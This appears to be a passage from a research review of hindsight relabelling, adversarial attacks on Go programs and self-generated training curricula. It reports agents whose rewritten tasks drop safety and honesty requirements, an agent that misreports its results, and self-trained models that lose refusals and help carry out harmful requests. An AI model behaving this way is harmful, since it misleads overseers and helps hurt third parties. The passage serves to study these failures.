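Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, go further and use every step to update the value for every goal, whether or not the run reached that goal. In the grid example, all 100 runs would then count towards the goal beyond the hazard, 25 as successes and 75 as failures, so the update would be unbiased without any weights. Matthews and colleagues wanted to extract more information from each run and did not test the method on tasks with hazards.

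The LEO method makes this practical by having one network output the values for all goals at once. With 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game, it ran 34% slower than training on a single goal, while relabelling every step separately for each goal was 264 times slower than LEO. LEO did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than simpler methods on easy ones, probably because the network has to divide its capacity among all the goals. Training a second, conventional network alongside LEO largely fixed this. The method needs a finite list of goals, so developers must divide a continuous space into a grid, which becomes impractical when goals have many dimensions.

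### Lucky runs in fixed datasets

The same problem arises when a robot learns only from a fixed dataset of past runs, because training goals often come from later states in the same run. A route can then look reliable because a few runs along it succeeded by luck. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call this a "path mirage" in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

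They tested this partly on teleport mazes from *OGBench* (2024), a standard set of tasks for such methods. Two entrances send the agent to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end, according to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026), so each entry has a one-in-three chance of trapping the agent. On one teleport dataset in *OGBench*, six methods averaged between 4% and 44% success. But five of the six scored 0% on a giant maze without teleporters, so randomness is not the only thing that makes these mazes difficult.

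*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its value estimates are too optimistic in random environments and leaves the correction to future work. The estimates don't account for which action the agent took, so they can't distinguish a good choice from luck.

Bae and colleagues' correction, Branch-aware Graph Planning, looks for places where similar runs go on to have very different outcomes and uses them as landmarks on a map. Before sending the agent to a landmark, the planner considers all the places that runs have reached from there, including those that did not lead to the goal. The method also trains on shorter stretches of each run, so that errors in the value estimates accumulate less.

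The largest reported gains were on long tasks with random outcomes. On one large maze without teleporters, the method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the best competitor. The method can also err in the opposite direction from HER. Its planner treats the distance from a dead end to the goal as infinite, so a single branch into a dead end can rule out a route, however unlikely that branch is.

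## Rewriting instructions to match what the model did

A robot's goal is often just a position, so relabelling swaps one position for another. A written instruction can contain many requirements, and rewriting it to fit a failed attempt can omit some of them. Researchers have relabelled instructions since at least *HIGhER* (2019), in which Cideron, Seurin and Strub trained a model to write a new instruction to fit each failed run, and rewarded the run as a success. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) presents its method as the first to apply the idea to language models.

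### How HiR turns a failure into a success

Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) is the method from *Replay Failures as Successes* that deletes missed constraints, meaning requirements written into the instruction. For each instruction, Zhang and colleagues follow five steps:

1. The model writes six answers.
2. A program checks constraints such as length and format, and a language model judges others such as style. An answer earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
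3. HiR selects two of the failed answers, sampling more if fewer than two failed.
4. It deletes the constraints that each selected answer missed, and gives the answer a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction.
5. The model trains on these two rewritten examples and on all six originals, with their original rewards.

The selection in step 3 uses the score

F = D + λI,

where I is the share of constraints the answer met, and D is the model's uncertainty about each token as it wrote, added up over the whole answer. The weight λ grows with the training step s:

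λ = 2 × 1.05^s.

The weight on the share of constraints met doubles about every 14 steps, reaching 23 after 50 steps and 263 after 100. Zhang and colleagues want varied answers early in training and nearly complete ones later. Under the formula as written, the early choice depends almost entirely on uncertainty. A 300-token answer with an average uncertainty of 0.2 has D = 60, while meeting one more constraint out of five adds 0.4 to the score at the start and 53 after 100 steps.

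### A constraint that rarely survives

In the earlier example of five independent requirements, the model meets each of the first four 90% of the time and the fifth 5% of the time. Suppose the fifth is "say so if you are unsure". If HiR drew answers at random, that requirement would remain in about 5% of the rewritten instructions, and each of the others would remain in about 90%.

Drawing only from failures lowers the 5% to 1.8%, because most answers that meet the fifth constraint are full successes, which don't need to be replayed in HiR. About 36 of 2,000 rewritten instructions would still include the requirement that the model say when it is unsure.

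Favouring nearly complete answers hardly changes this, because an answer that misses one constraint has an I of 0.8 regardless of which one it misses. Of the answers that miss exactly one constraint, 2.3% meet the fifth.

### What the original instruction still teaches

The fifth constraint remains in the original instruction, under which the same answer earns 0. Zhang and colleagues show that training on both versions increases

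α π(y | q′) − β π(y | q),

where π is the probability that the model gives the failed answer y, q is the original instruction, q′ is the shortened one, and α and β are positive. The two instructions differ only in the deleted constraints. To make y more likely under one and less likely under the other, the model has to respond to the words "say so if you are unsure".

In the example, 98% of the replayed failures provide this contrast for the fifth constraint, compared with about 10% for each of the others. The fifth constraint, which the model rarely meets, therefore gets the most training of this kind.

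But the contrast contains no example of a correct answer. It makes one overconfident answer less likely when the instruction asks for candour, but the model could give a different overconfident answer instead. Examples that meet the fifth constraint still have to come from the 5% of answers that happen to meet it.

The contrast also depends on the training algorithm. The derivation assumes that a failed answer to the original instruction has a negative advantage. Under GRPO, that advantage would be zero whenever all six answers failed, which would happen in 82% of groups in the example, and only the reward for the shortened instruction would remain. HiR builds on REINFORCE++ rather than GRPO.

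Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the model does learn to detect constraints. After HiR training, a small Llama model attended more to the words "capital letters" in an instruction that required them. They give only a few examples.

### Results on seven benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on seven benchmarks, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. "All-or-nothing" is reinforcement learning that rewards only complete success, and "averaged" rewards the share of constraints met. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one, written here by GPT-5, more probable relative to the other.

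| Benchmark | Before | DPO | All-or-nothing | Averaged | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.6 | 66.9 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| IFBench | 26.2 | 25.9 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| CFBench | 57.5 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| InfoBench | 49.4 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| ComplexBench | 49.1 | 48.9 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 53.3 |
| MulDimIF | 51.4 | 56.5 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| FollowBench | 61.5 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 65.1 |

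Across the three models, HiR had the best score in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on FollowBench, where DPO scored highest. IFBench is a useful test because its designers chose kinds of constraint that models are unlikely to have been trained on. It has only 294 prompts, so HiR's lead of 4.2 points over averaged rewards amounts to about 12 prompts.

The same language model judged answers during training and testing, which could inflate some scores. But code checks the constraints in IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF, and HiR's lead over averaged rewards was larger on these three benchmarks (3.7 to 5.9 points) than on the other four (1.7 to 3.4). Training on instructions left general ability largely intact, with scores on three tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge changing by between −2.4 and +2.8 points.

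Most of the benefit came from replaying failures, even when they were chosen at random. Replaying randomly chosen answers beat averaged rewards in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 1.9 points on average, and using the selection score added another 1.3 points. Random choice did better than the score only for Qwen2.5-7B on FollowBench. Zhang and colleagues also varied the starting value of λ. About 2 worked best, and HiR's advantage shrank markedly only at very small or very large values.

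### What a rising score can hide

These results count against a strong version of the neglect hypothesis. If deleting unmet constraints taught models to ignore constraints in general, scores that require meeting every constraint should have fallen, but they rose for all three models.

However, they are weak evidence about the rarest constraints, because those constraints barely affect the total. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's prompts resemble the example, with a 3.3% chance of complete success. If the model stopped meeting the fifth constraint, the benchmark score would fall by only 0.3 points, and a small improvement on easy constraints would outweigh that loss.

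Results for each constraint, grouped by how often the model met it before training, would show whether HiR neglects the hardest ones, but Zhang and colleagues don't report these results. They track accuracy on each problem during training and find that it rises more steadily with HiR than with averaged rewards, but a problem's average can hide one constraint that the model keeps failing.

The HiR experiments also don't test constraints about safety or honesty. The training set has 16,969 instructions with about seven constraints each, and code can check 62% of those constraints. The benchmarks also focus on things like length, format, keywords, style and content. An instruction to admit uncertainty is harder to check, because the judge must know whether the model had reason to be unsure. If the judge wrongly decided that a confident answer met this constraint, HiR would keep the constraint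 in the instruction and reward the answer for meeting it.

They also never train on the rewritten instructions alone, so their experiments can't show how much of the result depends on keeping the originals.

### Relabelling a robot's instructions

LfH, the robot method in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, also keeps the original instruction. It relabels a group of eight runs only if their average reward is below 0.8. LfH gives one failed run to a model that can interpret video, which writes an instruction for what the robot did, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot touched no object. The model then scores all eight runs against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 when the outcome is unclear. LfH adds the resulting training loss to the ordinary GRPO loss for the original task, with a cap so that a few bad labels can't dominate.

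Relabelling only the groups that struggled worked better than relabelling every group or a random 70% of them. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, which relabelled too few groups, also worked less well.

HiR shortens an instruction, but LfH can replace it entirely. If a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl and puts tape there instead, it might get credit for following an instruction to put tape in the bowl. On a physical robot, LfH raised success at the original task from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, though each method had only one training run. In simulation, LfH matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts.

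Practicing substitute tasks does not always keep a robot from learning the original one. In one simulation, a robot told to close a microwave never succeeded at first, and LfH gave it credit for other actions, such as putting a mug inside. By the end of training, it closed the microwave 94% of the time and no longer went for the mug when told to close the door. When the researchers shuffled the rewritten instructions among groups of runs but left the rewards unchanged, the success rate was 0%.

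The original task provides less correction in LfH than in HiR. LfH uses GRPO, so when every run in a group fails the original task, the robot learns only from the rewritten instruction.

LfH would also tend to lose requirements about how the robot should act. Its prompt contains questions about which objects the robot touched, where they moved and how they ended up, and it limits the new instruction to under 20 words. If a robot was told to move a cup to the shelf without spilling the drink but spilled it anyway, the new instruction might be "move the cup to the shelf". None of the experiments tests such a requirement.

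The researchers compared LfH with a method, adapted from *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, that only imitates relabelled runs. After 20 training steps, the imitation method succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. It differs from LfH in other ways besides lacking the original tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of keeping them.

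### Agents that train only on the rewritten tasks

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, drop the original tasks. Their agent proposes and attempts its own tasks in GitHub (code), Notion (notes) and PostgreSQL (databases), producing about 8,500 runs. A language model, told to "remove or weaken unsupported subtasks", then edits each task to match what the agent achieved. The agent learns by imitating its own runs as answers to the edited tasks.

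Some actions count more than others. If Lₜ measures how surprising the edited task is to a language model that has seen the run up to step t, the credit for that step is

wₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ.

Steps get a high weight if they make the edited task easier to guess and no weight if they don't. This filters out mistakes but also removes credit for work towards a deleted subtask.

If an agent is asked to copy a customer table and restrict who can read it, but only the copying works, the edited task would ask only for a copy. The run would then count as a good example of how to make one, and no other example would penalise leaving the table open. Editing can also drop safety checks that the agent did carry out, because the editing prompt prioritises successful changes and uses read-only steps only to identify what changed. If an agent checked for a backup before deleting data, for example, the edited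 task might not mention the check.

The average completion rate for whole tasks still rose from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 12.3% for rejection sampling. On Notion, training on the edited tasks gave 14.2% and training on the originals gave 7.1%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. It also isn't evidence against HiR, because Lyu and colleagues trained on the original tasks as if the failed runs had completed them, whereas HiR uses the original tasks to mark such answers as failures.

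In *NNetNav* (2024), an agent explores websites without a fixed task, and a language model writes the instructions afterwards. A requirement that never arises during exploration is therefore unlikely to enter training. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reruns the agent on each rewritten task instead of assuming that it would succeed. About half of the failing runs become passes, and the method still learns from the remaining failures.

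### Using the original task as a counterexample

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to testing what the original task contributes. Ding relabelled 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks with new goals and kept the 2,144 whose new goals passed checks by language models. Ding then used DPO to train the model to treat each attempt as a better match for its new goal than for its original one, the same contrast as in HiR.

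Qwen2.5-7B completed 26.5% of 200 held-out tasks with this contrast, 24.0% without it, and 17.8% when trained only on successful runs. The contrast helped, but most of the gain came from the relabelled runs. Removing the contrast also removed a whole stage of training, so some of the 2.5-point difference may be due to less training overall.

Relabelling also broadened the range of tasks. Ding sorted the tasks into 18 types. The relabelled goals covered 14 of them, and the successful runs covered 11. Three rare types, including price comparisons, appeared only among the relabelled goals. By this measure, relabelling neglects less than rejection sampling. But a wider range of tasks doesn't guarantee that each task keeps its difficult conditions.

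One of Ding's examples shows how conditions disappear. A user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that served vegan food and opened late on Sundays. The city had no Michelin-starred Italian restaurant, and a good answer would have said that. The rewritten goal asked for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. Ding notes that the run satisfies the missing conditions "vacuously", since the rewritten goal doesn't mention them.

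In the other example, an agent working on GitLab, a site for software projects, had to list a user's open issues that had not been updated in 30 days. It found 11 open issues, identified 8 as recently updated, and reported that none was out of date. Ding treats the list of old issues as empty, but these numbers imply that the agent overlooked three. The new goal is to list all open issues with their labels and dates, so the run becomes an example of success that still contains the mistaken report. Ding's contrast still marks the run as a poor match for the original request, but nothing marks the report itself as wrong.

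### Relabelling in favour of safety

Relabelling can also strengthen a safety requirement, if the rewriting removes a hint and keeps the requirement. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for simulated household tasks, such as putting a peach on a dirty plate, which is safe only if the agent wipes the plate first. When the agent broke a safety rule, *SafeBranch* returned the simulation to the step that caused the violation. A second model explained the problem, and the agent used the explanation as a hint to choose a safer action.

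They then deleted the hint from the prompt and trained the agent to prefer the safer action to its original, unsafe one, so it learned to act safely without a reminder. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 3.1% to 28.1%, while the share it completed at all, safely or not, fell from 65.6% to 59.4%. An agent trained only to imitate safe runs, with no unsafe actions for comparison, completed 21.9% of tasks safely, so the examples of safe behaviour account for much of the gain.

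The agent rarely completed these tasks safely on its own, so a method that kept only its safe successes would have had few examples to use. Lee and colleagues could find the failures because the benchmark came with explicit safety rules that a program could check.

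## Self-play in Go and the positions it missed

Success in Go is easy to check because every game has a winner. But self-play tests the model only in positions that it and its copy reach.

### How KataGo learns

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network whose two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. The program uses both to search possible continuations before it moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

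In training, KataGo plays both sides of each game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that one output of KataGo's network learns to imitate the results of the search and another learns to predict who won. Better outputs make the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

This loop has few ways to correct a mistake that both copies share. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. The copy that owns the group doesn't defend it, the other copy doesn't attack it, and the group survives to the end of the game. The result then seems to confirm the mistaken rating.

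Even a huge number of games may not help. The KataGo training site counts more than 95 million since November 2020. If such a group arose in one game in 100,000, and the opponent attacked it correctly 1% of the time, about 950 of those games would contain the group and only ten would show that it was in danger. (These two frequencies are invented.)

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo had come close to one.

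### Rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed ring. In the attack on KataGo, KataGo's ring encloses a few of the attacker's stones, and more of the attacker's stones surround it from outside. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have almost no empty points left next to them. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

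### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training an attacker program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not access its weights, and it learned only from its own moves. Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, which worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After they blocked that attack with a fixed rule, the same training method produced the cyclic attack.

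The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker used 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it. People can also learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games. Then, without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually any opponent.

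Other players have used cyclic attacks against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary human play may also rarely lead to these positions.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by adding the missing positions to self-play. From December 2022, 0.08% of games started from hand-written positions with the cyclic attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost all 50 of its games against a network trained this way, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after further training against such networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

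Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later seeded networks and two other defences. The table shows how new attackers, each using 600 visits, fared against them. The last column compares the computation used to train each side, including that used to train any earlier networks from which an attacker started.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo-style defender's visits | Attacker's win rate (%) | Attacker's compute (% of defender's) |
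|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attacker with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attacker with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
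| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Transformer network | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

(The first row gives 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated a higher training cost for KataGo.)

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attack and the new cyclic one to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. The attacker with the larger ring needed 293 more days of computing on one V100 (a data-centre chip) to beat that network, under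 1% of what KataGo's training had taken.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an attacker for nine rounds. KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. While training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but it remained vulnerable to the ninth attacker and to a separately trained one that had never faced the intermediate versions.

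The rounds did provide some protection. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had still worked easily against that much search. But the defence also weakened ordinary play, as the 2022 network won 66% of ordinary games against the version that had gone through all nine rounds.

The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore chose a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at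 32,768 visits.

The original attacker had never played the transformer, yet won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, training the attacker took almost five times as much compute as training the transformer, mostly because the transformer had little training by KataGo's standards. The extra training alone took about three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer.

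### Is self-play to blame?

The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate", because playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But they didn't test this by training the same network in a different way. They also don't rule out that the cause is deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

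Later evidence complicates the case against self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with both convolutional and transformer layers. Using material from 24 of the original attacker's games, they estimated a 70% chance of a successful attack against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against the mixed one.

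The convolutional network had the weakness without learning from self-play, so self-play can't be a necessary cause. Self-play and training on human games may both fail because strong humans and copies of KataGo rarely play out an attack on a ring. The mixed network's result suggests that architecture affects how severe the weakness is, although Ju and colleagues tested that network on a fixed set of games. Every defence in the earlier experiments worked fairly well against existing attacks.

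### Hard, or only missing?

Tseng and colleagues say that a human amateur defending a ring against their attacks can make the right moves "virtually 100% of the time". This suggests that KataGo failed because these positions were missing from its training. The speed of the first repair supports this. In the first of the nine rounds, KataGo's win rate against the original attacker levelled off after 14 days of computing on one V100, less than 0.1% of the computing used in its earlier training.

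The absence of these positions from self-play doesn't fully explain the problem. In later rounds, KataGo played thousands of games in which saving a ring decided the result, and it still lost to attackers that changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside. A human player would see these differences as minor and reply the same way, but KataGo learned the reply to each variant without learning the general rule.

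The requirement was therefore missing at first, and then proved hard for the network to learn in general. Pass rates from self-play would not have revealed either problem, because as long as neither copy attacks a ring, its owner appears to handle it perfectly. A weighting rule based on those results would treat the position as mastered, so giving difficult positions more weight helps only after something has exposed the difficulty.

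Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

### Choosing opponents the agent loses to

An earlier program, AlphaStar, included a remedy for some weaknesses of self-play. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, and ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the risk that self-play could cycle through the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent that keeps adapting to its latest opponent may forget how to beat older ones.

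They kept frozen copies of past agents in a "league" and drew opponents from it. Drawing them uniformly wastes many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beats. Prioritised sampling instead chooses opponent B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^a,

where x_B is the agent's current win rate against B, the sum runs over every opponent C in the league, and a is a positive number that controls how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. An opponent the agent always beats gets no games.

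Suppose a league has 100 opponents. The agent beats 99 of them 95% of the time, but it beats the last one, which has found an exploit, only 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 94%, which hides the weakness. The table shows how often each rule would select the last opponent.

| Sampling rule | Share of league games against the last opponent (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 |
| x(1 − x) | 2 |
| (1 − x)^½ | 4 |
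| 1 − x | 15 |
| (1 − x)² | 77 |

The rule x(1 − x) gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents. GRPO gives prompts a weight of the same form when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Vinyals and colleagues used the rule for struggling agents, because such agents can learn little from games against a far stronger opponent.

AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games as self-play and 50% against past players chosen by prioritised sampling. In the remaining 15%, they played opponents they could no longer beat and past "exploiters", separate agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. Some safety training for language models now divides roles in a similar way, with one copy of the model attacking and another defending.

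In a simplified test, self-play alone produced almost the same skill rating as an even mixture of self-play and prioritised sampling, which favours difficult past versions as opponents (1,519 against 1,540). But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Uniform sampling of past versions reached about 70% on this measure, so most of the protection against forgetting came from keeping old opponents rather than prioritising difficult ones. Without self-play, prioritising difficult opponents raised the skill rating from 1,143 to 1,273.

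Prioritised sampling can't select an opponent that isn't in the league. If no past version of KataGo attacked a ring, replaying those versions in any proportion wouldn't fix the weakness. AlphaStar's design addresses this with exploiters, and adding them raised the main agents' rating in the simplified test from 1,540 to 1,824. The exploiters probably missed some weaknesses too. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that giving exploiters specific goals made them much better at finding flaws. Vinyals and colleagues also point out that their matches against people didn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist an opponent who played it repeatedly and looked for exploits.

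Researchers still use prioritised sampling, sometimes in a weak form. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built around a fighting game, uses ordinary self-play for 80% of games and applies the square-root rule to the rest. The difficult opponent in the example above would account for only 0.8% of all games under this scheme.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents might discover cyclic attacks automatically, but they didn't test this in Go. KataGo's training has continued, and in April 2026 the project began using a much larger network for self-play. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks, the strongest of which gives significantly better analysis for the same amount of search.

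Greater strength in ordinary play is poor evidence of how well KataGo judges rings. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin won the deciding game by securing territory and avoiding fights, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Pelrine had given a much earlier version of KataGo nine stones and won with the cyclic attack. There appears to be no published test of cyclic attacks on the 2026 networks, so it is unknown whether they still misjudge rings.

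## Models that set their own tasks, and the loss of refusals

Self-play in Go can miss important positions, but the rules fix what the program has to do. Some language models also write their own training tasks, so they get no practice at requirements those tasks leave out. Refusing harmful requests is one of the requirements missing from the tasks in two prominent systems, Absolute Zero and SEAgent.

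### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on small programming tasks that it wrote for itself. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest, for example by predicting the output. Training repeats four steps:

1. As proposer, the model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
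2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program fails, gives two different outputs or uses packages that could damage the computer.
3. As solver, the same model attempts the task several times.
4. Python checks the answers, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

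0 when s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues wanted tasks of moderate difficulty, although under this formula a task solved only once earns the most. On average the reward does favour a middle range, because very hard tasks usually produce no success at all. With eight attempts at a task with pass rate p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest at a pass rate of about 26%. It is 0.65 there, compared with 0.13 at a pass rate of 2% and 0.10 at 90%.

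The method worked well on the skills the model practised. Starting from a single trivial program, a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests.

Every task that passes the filter has an answer that Python can check, so refusing a task or admitting ignorance always counts as wrong and earns at best −0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer in the right format. The filter's "program safety" step only bars the risky packages. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained this way sometimes wrote worrying reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and recommended work on safety-aware training.

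### SEAgent

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A second model judges each of the agent's actions, and a third, Qwen2.5-72B, writes new tasks based on the agent's recent successes and failures.

Training on each program begins with about 150 basic tasks. After each phase, the task writer receives the judge's verdicts and a description of what changed on the screen. It then updates a guidebook to the software and writes harder tasks to suit the agent's current ability. GRPO rewards the agent for matching actions the judge marked correct, and a separate penalty discourages actions that led to failure. After three phases and a final stage that combined what the agent had learned about five programs, its success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

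The judge checks for actions that move the task forward. An agent that objected to a task would make no progress on it, and nothing in the curriculum requires tasks that the agent should refuse.

### Safety before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues, whose study of "misevolution" also covered the coding agent with a memory, tested what happened to safety when these methods changed a model's weights. They compared four Absolute Zero models with their starting points on four benchmarks:

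- HarmBench, with 400 harmful requests
- HEx-PHI, with 300 harmful instructions
- SALAD-Bench, with more than 21,000 questions
- RedCode-Gen, with 160 requests for malicious code, which they gave only to the coding models

The first three columns of results show the percentage of responses that a judge model rated safe. The last column shows the refusal rate on prompts that the model should always have refused.

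| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell. The smallest drops could be noise, but SALAD-Bench is large enough that its drops of 6 to 9 points could not be.

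The refusal rates on RedCode-Gen are the clearest evidence. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterwards. Irrelevant or broken code doesn't count as a refusal on this benchmark. On the others, a response can count as safe because it is too poor to be harmful, so a model might look less safe only because it became more capable.

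Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate fell gradually throughout the run. A third method, AgentGen, trains an agent on planning tasks in environments that a language model generates. It also made its model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, less safe.

The SEAgent test used 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers. The share of tasks in which the agent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tasks, though each of the ten categories had only about 14 tasks.

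The trained agent also showed unsafe intentions more often in most categories, according to a judge model. A more capable agent will complete more actions of every kind, including unsafe ones, but this measure doesn't depend on finishing the task. The original agent refused some harmful instructions that the trained one carried out. In one example, a user wanted to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, and the trained agent opened an image editor and began adding a caption.

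SEAgent is a less direct test of a self-generated curriculum than Absolute Zero, because SEAgent's final stage included supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers) on 3,500 successful runs. That step alone could have weakened its refusals.

### Is the self-made curriculum to blame?

Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions that Absolute Zero had generated and found only harmless programming material, so the model had not learned from harmful examples. They then used supervised learning to fine-tune the original Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on every correctly solved task from the self-play run, a method close to rejection sampling. The HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with self-play reinforcement learning, and from 70.5% to 52.25% with supervised fine-tuning.

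They suggest that pressure to optimise for the task may be a main cause of the decline. The experiment shows that the training method matters, since fine-tuning on much the same tasks did more than twice as much damage. It can't show whether self-made tasks are worse than human-written ones, because both versions used self-made tasks.

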